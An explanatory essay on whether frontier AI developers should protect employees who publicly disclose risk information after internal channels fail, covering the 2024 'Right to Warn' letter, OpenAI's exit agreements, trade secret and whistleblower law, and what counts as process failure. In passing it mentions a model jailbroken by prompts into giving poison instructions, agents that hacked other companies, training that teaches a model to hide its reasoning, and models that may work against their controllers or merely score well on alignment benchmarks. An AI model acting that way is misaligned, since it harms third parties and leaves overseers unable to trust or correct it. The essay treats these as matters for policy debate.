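# Should frontier AI developers let employees disclose risk information publicly after internal processes fail?

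## The request for a right to warn the public, and how it arose

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees are usually the first to learn that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safety test went badly, and their contracts usually forbid them to tell outsiders. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to change this. The last and most far-reaching of its four requests was that companies not punish people who make confidential information about risks public after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

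A company that agreed to the request could still treat the information as confidential, but it would promise not to act against current or former staff who gave it to the press or published it themselves, if certain conditions were met. Whether frontier developers should make that promise is a narrower question than whether whistleblowers deserve protection. The signatories framed their request this way because of what AI companies had been asking people to sign.

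### The contracts that keep staff quiet

An employee who joins an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA). It covers almost any non-public information, from the design of a model to what a manager said in a safety meeting, and it normally outlasts the job. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that is true and reveals nothing confidential. Companies mostly ask for this when someone leaves, often in exchange for severance pay.

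Most jobs in the United States are "at will," meaning the employer can end them at any time for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. An employee who is fired a month after complaining about a safety test therefore has to prove that the complaint led to the firing, even though the employer never had to give a reason in writing.

Equity gives a company leverage over former employees. Technology workers often accept a lower salary in return for shares or similar units, which often make up most of their pay, according to Business Insider. They earn this equity over several years, and the portion already earned is called "vested". Vested equity ordinarily belongs to the employee as securely as wages already paid, and a California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

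The confidentiality agreement is probably the most important of these restraints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that Adam Scholl co-wrote on the forum LessWrong, drew a reply from a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The former employee pointed out that any criticism based on something a person saw inside the company already breaches confidentiality, so a non-disparagement clause makes a difference only to critics who work from public information. They also described softer pressures, saying that a company might collaborate less readily with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. If this account is right, a company could abolish all its non-disparagement clauses and still leave the main restraint in place.

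### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and safety, with a focus on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what followed. On 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He believed the refusal had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He added that he was "still not completely free to speak", because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, and so he could not give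 the evidence for his opinions.

Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. The agreement barred people leaving OpenAI from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Anyone who broke it was also liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

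Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. Even former staff disagreed about what it prohibited. According to the post, one clause forbade anything that might hurt OpenAI's finances, but Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that it only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships. Another former employee had since received legal advice that the whole document was unlikely to be enforceable. But the secrecy clause could be effective even if it never reached a court, because outsiders who didn't know about the contract could easily mistake former employees' silence for contentment.

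OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post in full. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the clawback terms. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Fortune (2025), which reported the declaration, noted that Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and that the filing supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. These are reasons to treat his claim with some caution, but they don't make it wrong.

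OpenAI formally withdrew the terms in a memo of 23 May. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company confirmed it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

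The release did not lift every restriction. One recipient reported that the email freed them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms "but nothing else". Another wanted to announce the release but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply, and asked the human resources department for permission to mention it. The legal analysis site Lawfare, which AIWI quotes, pointed out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law and that any other AI company could still draft the same contract.

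### The letter and its reception

The open letter appeared twelve days after the memo. William Saunders, who signed the letter, had told reporters that the NDAs and OpenAI's dismissal of his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner prompted the four principles, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name as former OpenAI employees, as did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent researchers in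 the field, endorsed the letter. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

Their argument starts from what companies know. AI developers hold information about the abilities of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, they have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements leave those employees with nobody to tell except the company that may be causing the problem. Whistleblower law did not fill the gap, in the signatories' view, because it centres on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They therefore asked companies for four commitments:

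1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
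4. Not to retaliate against current or former staff who publicly share confidential information about risks when other processes have failed.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, pointed to a new Safety and Security Committee and to the Integrity Line, an anonymous staff hotline opened that spring. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME, and neither Google nor Anthropic responded to the New York Post (2024). Anthropic did act on the first commitment. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda wrote that he had signed such an agreement in return for a cash payment when he left Anthropic in 2022. The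 company released him from it at his request.

Meanwhile a second challenge to OpenAI's contracts was under way, on a different footing. In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices American securities markets, and on 1 July they followed it with a letter to its chair. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, sets out the alleged violations:

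- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained violations.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure clause, to have the company tell past and present staff of their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the SEC took any action, so these remain allegations. The allegations also concern only what an employee may tell the government, so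 a complete victory for the whistleblowers would still have left OpenAI free to punish anyone who took the same documents to a newspaper.

The complaint led senators to question OpenAI. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes a spokesperson affirming employees' right to raise issues with any federal, state or local government agency. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) noted that OpenAI said this right was in its employee handbook, and asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with a signed employment agreement. That question is worth asking about any company's promise on disclosure. By August 2024, OpenAI had conceded most of the first commitment and had a hotline that partly met the second, but its public replies did not address the fourth.

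### What the fourth principle asks for

The fourth principle contains several conditions, some of which the signatories left open.

The fourth principle covers "current and former employees". It omits contractors, outside testers and board members, although all of them may know what employees know. Under it, the company agrees not to retaliate, a term the signatories do not define but which ordinarily includes dismissal, lawsuits and the loss of equity. The first principle bars the company from making or enforcing the offending agreement, whereas the fourth leaves the confidentiality agreement in force and only bars the company from punishing a particular kind of breach. A promise that still allowed the company to sue over such a breach would be worth very little to the person relying on it, although someone could object that suing to enforce a valid contract is not retaliation.

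The fourth principle applies to "risk-related confidential information". Under the third principle, staff may speak publicly only if trade secrets (roughly, information that is valuable because it is secret) remain protected. The signatories did not repeat that condition in the fourth. They may have meant it to carry over, or they may have thought that a failed process changes what a person may reveal. The text supports either reading, and a company asked to sign up to the principle would want to know which one they intended.

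The signatories accept that anyone reporting a concern "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". They say this of "any effort" to report, so it applies even after every process has failed. For instance, an employee who can show that the company skipped a test should do so without publishing the test itself.

The signatories then say that if an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should take their concerns there "initially". The process has to reach all of the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A hotline that ends inside the company would not qualify, and OpenAI's Integrity Line would not have met the standard on its own. If no adequate process exists, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public" without trying anything else first.

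That last phrase is ambiguous. It refers to concerns, while the principle's opening sentence refers to confidential information, and it describes staff as retaining a freedom that, by the signatories' own account, their contracts had already taken away. It most naturally means that a company with no adequate process should not punish a careful public disclosure, but a company could read it as permission only to voice worries. The signatories also do not say when an adequate process has failed. It has presumably failed if a board never replies, but the letter does not address the much harder case in which a board investigates, disagrees and explains why.

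### Four freedoms that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over employee warnings runs together things that a company or a legislature could grant separately.

Kokotajlo risked his equity for the freedom to criticise his former employer without revealing its secrets. A former employee with that freedom can call a company reckless in a national newspaper, but cannot describe the confidential meeting that convinced him.

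Confidential reporting to a regulator, by contrast, lets employees share secret information, but only with an official who receives it in confidence. The SEC complaint concerned this freedom, as did a September 2026 alert from New York's attorney general. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes the alert, which urged workers at AI companies to report such practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. A company can sincerely support this kind of reporting and still dismiss anyone who contacts a journalist.

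Under the fourth principle, a company would give its employees permission to go public. That permission can cover risks that no law mentions, and a company can grant it without waiting for a legislature. But it binds only that company, so it would not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a business partner from suing if its own secrets were in the same document.

A legal right to go public comes from statutes and courts and does not depend on the employer's consent. In the United States, this right is patchy. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law bases protection on who receives the warning, when it should base it on the warning itself. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that ordinary whistleblower statutes did not help the 2024 signatories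 because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. This is the main reason for asking companies for protection. The fourth principle would be nearly redundant if the law already protected a careful public warning about a lawful but dangerous project.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The request was mostly a matter of principle for two years, but it became a practical one in the second half of 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into other companies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three dismissed employees accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company maintained that they had mishandled sensitive information. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*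 that the dispute showed AI labs still decide by themselves what the public hears about their safety incidents. Google also came under pressure. It had not responded to reporters about the 2024 letter, and in November 2026 its own researchers were asking for much the same thing, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

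## Risk-related information, confidential information and trade secrets

The open letter did not settle whether an employee whose warnings had gone unanswered could publish a trade secret. Saunders, one of the signatories, gave his own answer in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He divided what an AI employee might know into classes and stated which class each of the letter's four principles covers.

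He defines a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause harm later. "Confidential information" is anything about the company that isn't public. Trade secrets, which he groups with other intellectual property, are a much smaller part of it. They are information about how the company's AI and software work, which another organisation could use to build the same thing and erode the company's advantage. Internal discussions are confidential but not trade secrets, and neither are details of safety systems that give no competitive edge.

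Risk-related information is defined by its subject and confidential information by who knows it, so the classes overlap. Staff salaries are confidential but have no bearing on risk, while a flaw that outside researchers have already published is risk-related but no longer confidential. The fourth principle concerns information that is both, and the hardest disputes are over the part of it that is also a trade secret.

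Saunders reads the first principle as covering only opinions and public information, the second as covering any confidential information related to a concern, and the third as excluding trade secrets and other intellectual property. He writes that the fourth covers "All Confidential Information related to a concern", so trade secrets lose their protection once the other processes have failed.

Saunders still expects employees to show restraint. In one of his examples, an employee called Eve reports a concern through an anonymous process that promises a reply within 30 days. When none comes, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. Saunders approves of this, but not of a version in which Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. He speaks only for himself and calls the four commitments "principles,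 not laws", so other signatories may have intended a narrower permission.

Few employees may need a right to disclose that covers trade secrets. To explain why confidentiality rules reach too far, Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions. An employee could report this without revealing how the technology works.

### Hazardous information

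Saunders has no separate class for hazardous information, meaning information whose publication could itself help someone cause harm. Suppose an employee learns that a certain series of prompts gets a model to give usable instructions for making a poison. The prompts are confidential and risk-related. They may not be a trade secret, because they are probably worth little to a competitor, but publishing them would help poisoners.

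Hazardous information may or may not also belong to one of the other classes. The weights of a powerful model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system, are both hazardous and a trade secret. A flaw that an AI model finds in another company's software is hazardous even if the AI developer has no commercial reason to keep it secret. A list of customers and the prices they pay can be a trade secret without being hazardous.

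The distinction matters because trade secrecy protects the owner, who can give it up, while secrecy about a hazard protects third parties. Publication could still harm them after a company's board has ignored an employee's email. Employees could publish the poison prompts if the company prohibited only the disclosure of trade secrets, and its customer list if it prohibited only the disclosure of hazardous information.

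### The legal test for a trade secret

American federal law has a broader definition of a trade secret than Saunders does. The test is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets, which Congress amended through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Any business, financial, scientific or technical information can qualify if it meets two conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
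- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Business plans and financial data can therefore be trade secrets, although nobody could use them to rebuild a model and Saunders would call them only confidential. A company and an employee could both promise to respect "trade secrets" but mean different things by the term.

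Whether risk information qualifies as a trade secret depends mostly on the condition about economic value. Before 2016 the statute referred to information unknown to "the public". Congress replaced those words with a reference to people who can obtain economic value from the information, according to the commentary to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A natural test is therefore what a competitor could do with the information. A competitor could save months of experiments by obtaining a training recipe, but learning that a developer skipped a safety test would give it nothing to build with.

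A company could answer that the competitor would gain customers. This argument has some support in the text, which mentions value from the "disclosure or use" of information. But any embarrassing fact about a business is useful to its rivals in that way. If this were enough, evidence of a company's negligence would be the company's property.

Anyone who discloses a trade secret without consent, knowing they had a duty to keep it secret, has misappropriated it. Motive is not part of the definition, so an employee who publishes model weights to warn the world is in the same legal position as one who publishes them out of spite, unless an exception applies.

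### The immunity for confidential reports

Congress created one such exception in 2016, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). It frees a person from criminal and civil liability under every federal and state trade secret law, provided that the disclosure passes each of these tests:

1. **Recipient.** The person tells a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney.
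2. **Manner.** The person does so in confidence. They may go through an intermediary, since the statute allows disclosure "directly or indirectly".
3. **Purpose.** The person acts solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The U.S. Code also lets a person put a trade secret in a court filing if the filing is under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, and they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee they did not notify. Contractors and consultants count as employees for these purposes, so the immunity is in that respect wider than the open letter's fourth principle.

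Publication does not meet the immunity's requirements for who receives a disclosure and how it is made, because a journalist is neither an official nor an attorney and a newspaper article is not a disclosure in confidence. Many AI warnings would also fail the purpose requirement. An employee who believes that a lawful project is dangerous has no violation to report, so the immunity would not cover even a private letter to a regulator.

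The immunity also doesn't cover disclosure to an independent testing organisation, one of the three recipients that the open letter's anonymous process would include, because such an organisation is not a government official. The immunity applies to liability under trade secret law, and its wording does not mention claims for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It doesn't protect someone who broke into a system to get the information.

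### Exceptions for the public interest

Some legal authorities go further and excuse disclosure to the public. They differ on whether the company must have done something wrong, a question that matters most to an employee worried about a lawful project.

In the United States, the best legal authority for disclosing a trade secret to warn the public is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow such summaries but don't have to. According to its commentary, a court is likely to recognise a privilege to disclose a trade secret that is relevant to public health or safety, to a crime or civil wrong, or to another matter of substantial public concern. Because health and safety are listed separately from crimes and civil wrongs, the privilege can apply even if the secret's owner hasn't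 broken the law. It depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person acquired the secret. For example, a former employee who publishes secrets in revenge for losing a job remains liable.

An employee would be unwise to rely on this. The American Law Institute itself noted that there was little case law on such disclosures. Its summary also predates the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act by two decades, and a company could argue that Congress deliberately left public disclosures unprotected when it gave whistleblowers immunity only for confidential reports.

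The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets rules that member states must put into their own law. Under Article 5, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Because this exception is not limited to illegal activity, it might well protect an employee who revealed that a company had secretly broken its own published safety commitments. It probably would not protect an employee who revealed that a company had built a dangerous model while keeping all its commitments, though that employee could try the separate exception for freedom of expression.

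The exception resulted from a dispute over how much to protect whistleblowers. The European Commission's first draft paid them little attention, according to Abazi (2016), and the European Parliament pushed for more. German employers complained in BDI/BDA's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the resulting protection for informants was too strong. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament worried that it was too weak, because whistleblowers would have to prove that they had acted in the public interest, under a definition of trade secrets broader than Germany's existing one.

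The EU's later Whistleblower Directive eases part of that burden. In its chapter *Protection Measures* (European Union, 2020), Article 21 removes all liability for a report or public disclosure if the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary for revealing a breach. This protection expressly covers liability for disclosing trade secrets or breaching confidentiality, and under Article 24 no employment contract can waive it. If the employee shows that they made a disclosure and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected.

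The directive's protection is much stronger than anything in American trade secret law, but it covers only people who reveal breaches of the laws on the directive's list and who meet its separate conditions for going public. The directive also does not change the rules on classified information or legal privilege (European Union, 2024), so an employee could not use it to justify publishing a lawyer's advice to the board.

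English judges went further in separating danger from wrongdoing. *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) concerned the Lion Intoximeter, a breath-testing device that police used on motorists. Two former employees of the manufacturer approached the press with four internal documents, which indicated that the device had faults and that courts might have wrongly convicted a significant number of drivers. The manufacturer obtained an injunction against the former employees and Express Newspapers, but the Court of Appeal lifted it.

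The judges accepted that the documents were confidential, that the employees had taken them unlawfully, and that nobody had proved any wrongful conviction. Lord Justice Stephenson held that the court must not stop the newspaper from publishing the information, because the matter affected the liberty of an unknown number of people. The manufacturer relied on an old rule that confidentiality gives way only when it hides "iniquity", but Lord Justice Griffiths could see "no sensible reason" to limit the defence that way.

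An employee with proof that a widely used model had failed a safety test would be in a similar position, holding evidence of a risk but not of harm or a crime. The case is a limited precedent because the court was deciding whether to block publication before a trial, and did not rule on whether an employer may dismiss whoever disclosed the information. Stephenson also observed that an informer sometimes serves the public better by going to the police or another responsible body.

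The publicity drew a government response. In March 1984, a Home Office minister answered a parliamentary question about the Daily Express reports by describing how the machine checked its calibration before and after each test (Hansard, 1984). By May 1985, the government had a forensic science report on the Lion device and another model and had promised to publish it (Hansard, 1985). Neither answer shows that the machine was unreliable.

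### Taking documents

Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics, took far more than the four documents the Lion employees took. She copied almost eleven gigabytes of data after learning that the company was going to end her job (National Law Review, 2011). She was considering a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the US government. When General Dynamics sued her over the confidentiality agreement she had signed, she argued that public policy should excuse people who gather evidence of fraud. The Ninth Circuit declined to excuse her in *Cafasso v General Dynamics* (2011).

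The court did not rule out protecting an employee who took files more selectively. It objected to how much Cafasso took and to her failure to show why she needed so much. She wanted the files for litigation, and someone who copied an AI company's servers for the press could hardly expect more lenient treatment. European law is less strict about how a person obtained information. Under Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive, a person is not liable for acquiring information unless the acquisition was itself a crime, but they must still have reasonable grounds to think that what they disclose is necessary.

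An employee who leaks a board email word for word may also face a copyright claim that an employee who describes it would avoid. In *Hyde Park Residence v Yelland* (2000, BAILII), The Sun had printed security camera stills to show that Princess Diana spent only 28 minutes at a villa in Paris. The Court of Appeal held that the newspaper had used more than it needed, because it could have reported the times and said that a witness had seen the pictures. The court added that the copyright statute gave judges no general power to excuse copying in the public interest.

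### Sorting what an employee might know

The table applies the American trade secret test and the definition of hazardous information to ten things an employee of a frontier developer might know, all of them confidential. A court could disagree with several of the entries.

| Information | Trade secret? | Hazardous to publish? | What an employee could reveal without the secret part |
|---|---|---|---|
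| Model weights | Yes | Yes, if the model is powerful | That the company guards them badly |
| A training method | Usually | Sometimes | That it makes the model harder to supervise |
| A failed safety evaluation | Rarely the result, perhaps the details | Sometimes | Which danger the evaluation concerned, and that the model failed |
| The questions used in that evaluation | Possibly | Often, in biology or hacking | Which ability they measure |
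| A skipped test | Hardly ever | No | Nearly everything |
| An undisclosed incident | Rarely | Until the company fixes the cause | What happened, when, and whom it affected |
| A board email | Some passages, perhaps | Rarely | The decision and the reasons for it, in paraphrase |
| An unpatched flaw | Sometimes | Yes | That a serious flaw exists, and how long the company has known |
| The computing power set aside for safety work | Possibly | No | Whether the company kept a public promise about it |
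| The launch date of an unreleased model | Often, until the launch | No | That the schedule leaves too little time for testing |

A skipped test is the easiest risk to disclose without revealing trade secrets, because the employee only has to say what the company did and need not describe any design or method. The same is largely true of an incident. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts* (1939) excluded one-off business events from its definition of a trade secret, and one of its examples was the release date of a new model. American law has since dropped the requirement of continuous use, so a launch date can now qualify, but information about an incident must still be valuable to a competitor.

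A failed evaluation is a harder case because trade secret law can protect "negative" information, meaning knowledge of what does not work. If engineers tried an expensive safeguard and it failed, a competitor that heard about it could avoid the same mistake. But the public doesn't need the engineering details to understand that a model on sale will help a novice make a weapon. Under the trade treaty rule in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*, governments must keep secret the undisclosed test data that makers of new drugs and farm chemicals submit for approval, "except where necessary to protect the public". The rule gives employees no rights, but it shows that commercially valuable test results can be disclosed when public safety requires it.

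An employee may be unable to warn the public about a training method without revealing a trade secret. Suppose a company rewards a model in a way that teaches it to hide its reasoning. An employee could disclose only that fact, but other researchers might not believe it without the details, and a competitor might still learn something from it. The legal scholar Christopher Morten describes a similar problem for regulators, who hold information about a product's safety that also contains valuable proprietary knowledge. A regulator can examine that knowledge in private, whereas a newspaper's readers have to either trust the warning or see the details themselves.

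Even a brief public disclosure about an unpatched flaw or poorly guarded model weights carries some danger. Announcing that a company guards its weights badly tells thieves which company to target. An employee can reduce the danger by leaving out the location and nature of the weakness, but can't eliminate the danger entirely.

In most of the ten cases, then, an employee could give the substance of a warning without revealing a trade secret, although leaving the secret out would often make the warning less credible. These are also cases where outsiders know least. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

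### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to resist a permission that covers trade secrets. A trade secret remains secret if a regulator receives it in confidence, but publication ends its protection because information that competitors generally know no longer qualifies, and a court order cannot restore it. Employees may also misjudge what is valuable. Merely learning that a certain approach worked can save a competitor the expense of finding out, and a researcher focused on safety may not notice that a single sentence has revealed this.

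OpenAI (2026) added a national security argument when it published its Raising Concerns Policy in January. The company said it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It said that because its technology matters to American national security, it still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except through legally protected disclosures such as reports to government agencies.

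The national security argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights and for methods that a hostile state could copy. It does not justify hiding the fact that a company skipped a test, because a foreign laboratory could not use that information. A company's secrets also do not become state secrets because its technology is important, since governments classify information under a separate system with its own rules and penalties. Information that would help an enemy if published belongs in the class of hazardous information. If a company relies on trade secrecy instead, it will protect commercial information such as its price list for reasons that apply only to its weights.

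OpenAI's distinction also does not cover most of the disputed information. In its announcement, the company did not say whether staff may tell a newspaper about confidential matters that are not trade secrets. These matters include skipped tests, incidents, most board emails and everything that Saunders would place under the third principle. An employee who read only the announcement could not tell whether describing a safety meeting to a reporter counts as raising a concern or as breaking a confidentiality agreement.

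The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. It did not name the bills. The argument is weak against a bill that protects only confidential reports to officials about suspected violations, because federal law has allowed employees to include trade secrets in such reports since 2016. It is stronger against a bill that protects disclosure to the press.

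### How far the label can stretch

Critics reply that a company can call almost anything a trade secret. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues that such secrecy is one of the main obstacles to holding the makers of algorithms accountable. She writes that American courts have too often refused to let defendants see the source code behind the evidence used to convict them. She proposes whistleblower protection as part of the remedy.

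Trade secret law partly supports the critics. The information only has to give a company a more than trivial commercial advantage, according to the American Law Institute, and the company's precautions count as evidence that the information is valuable. A developer that restricts access to every document therefore strengthens its claim that all of them are trade secrets.

If a contract calls something a trade secret, a court will give that some weight, but the employee can still dispute it. The company has to define the secret precisely enough for the court to test it. Whether a confidentiality agreement is reasonable depends mainly on whether the information is a trade secret, and a court may refuse to enforce the agreement when the likely harm to the public outweighs the company's interest. European law similarly requires a legitimate interest in secrecy and excludes trivial information.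 In California, where several leading developers are headquartered, the Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it in court only if this will not "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

The critics are therefore wrong about what a company could prove in court, but largely right about what happens before a case reaches court. Most employees will treat the company's label as legally binding, because the company's interpretation is the only one available when they decide whether to speak, and they know that even a successful defence could take years and be very expensive.

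A developer that adopted the fourth principle but kept an exception for trade secrets would have to say who decides what the exception covers. If it covers anything the company marks as secret, the company could mark the record of a skipped test secret. If it covers only information that meets the legal definition of a trade secret, the company would first have to identify the secret and explain what a competitor could do with it.

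## What it means for internal processes to fail

The fourth principle protects an employee who goes public "after other processes have failed", but the signatories did not define failure. A company could define it so narrowly that politely answering every email would count as a working process, while an employee could define it broadly enough to include losing an argument. Disputes over such disclosures would often be about whether internal processes had failed, because the employee has to judge this alone and before going public.

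### Six forms of failure

Saunders describes a good process at an imaginary company, AICorp. Staff can send an anonymous concern at once to every board member, an official at a relevant regulator and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. No single recipient can suppress the report, and nobody has to trust the company to handle it alone. In his example of a bad process, AICorp runs a phone line to one board member, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet. Real processes can fail in at least six ways.

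A company may have no internal process, or only a hotline that doesn't accept the employee's concern, which amounts to the same thing. For example, an engineer might tell the hotline staff that a lawful product is too dangerous to release and learn that they handle only fraud and harassment. The test is whether the employee could have named someone whose job included receiving this kind of concern.

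An internal process also fails if anyone named in a complaint can read it first, choose the investigator or close the case. Suppose a researcher reports that the head of safety approved a test that was never run, and hotline staff forward the report to the head of safety. The process has failed, even if that person then acts honourably.

Silence is the easiest failure to prove when a company has set a deadline for responding. In Saunders's example, Eve went to a reporter after AICorp left her concern unanswered for 30 days. AICorp's policy required a response by a deadline "indicating how the concern will be addressed", so an automatic acknowledgement wouldn't count. Failure is harder to prove when a company sets no deadline, because it can stay silent for months without missing one.

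A company's response can be inadequate even if it arrives on time. It is inadequate if it could not deal with the danger, given the facts as the company sees them. For example, managers might confirm that the system monitoring a model has been off for a month, thank the employee who reported it, and leave it off.

An internal process can fail by harming the people who use it, either by revealing who they are against their wishes or by leaving them worse off for reporting. Anonymity software offers little protection in a small team. If three people saw a test result and one of them reports it, a manager can probably work out who it was. A colleague who then sees the reporter lose her project has good reason not to use the same channel.

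An internal process can fail by being too slow, meaning that it needs more time than remains before serious, irreversible harm. A process that is fast enough for payroll fraud may be too slow for a model launch. If an employee finds a grave flaw on Wednesday, the launch is on Friday, and the safety committee doesn't meet until next month, the employee knows from the start that the process will fail. Employees could easily abuse this criterion, since an anxious person can see any launch as an emergency.

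### Failure or disagreement

Suppose a biologist at a frontier developer thinks that a new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The test results are ambiguous. She reports her concern, and a committee of the board interviews her and orders a second evaluation. Two weeks later, it tells her in writing why it considers the safeguards sufficient. She reads the reasons and still disagrees. The process has not failed by any of the six tests. If the company lets her publish anyway, it in effect allows anyone who loses an argument about risk to go public without punishment. But if it forbids her to publish and she turns out to be right, the public might not learn of the danger until there is an outbreak.

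OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff who don't fully agree with an outcome to consider whether the people responsible acted with good intent, on sound reasoning and after meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This principle is hard to fault, but an employee often sees only the decision and can't check the intent or debate behind it.

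OpenAI's review of safety concerns might not settle the matter for the employee who raised the concern. The review is meant to determine whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. The compliance team may conclude that the concern involves a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already made. A reckless decision by well-informed executives could pass such a review, unless the compliance team chose to escalate it.

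The decision is also hard to judge on its merits. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI models would work against the people meant to control them. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. While an engineer can show that a breath-testing device gives false readings, nobody can yet show in the same way that a board has misjudged the risk of losing control of an AI.

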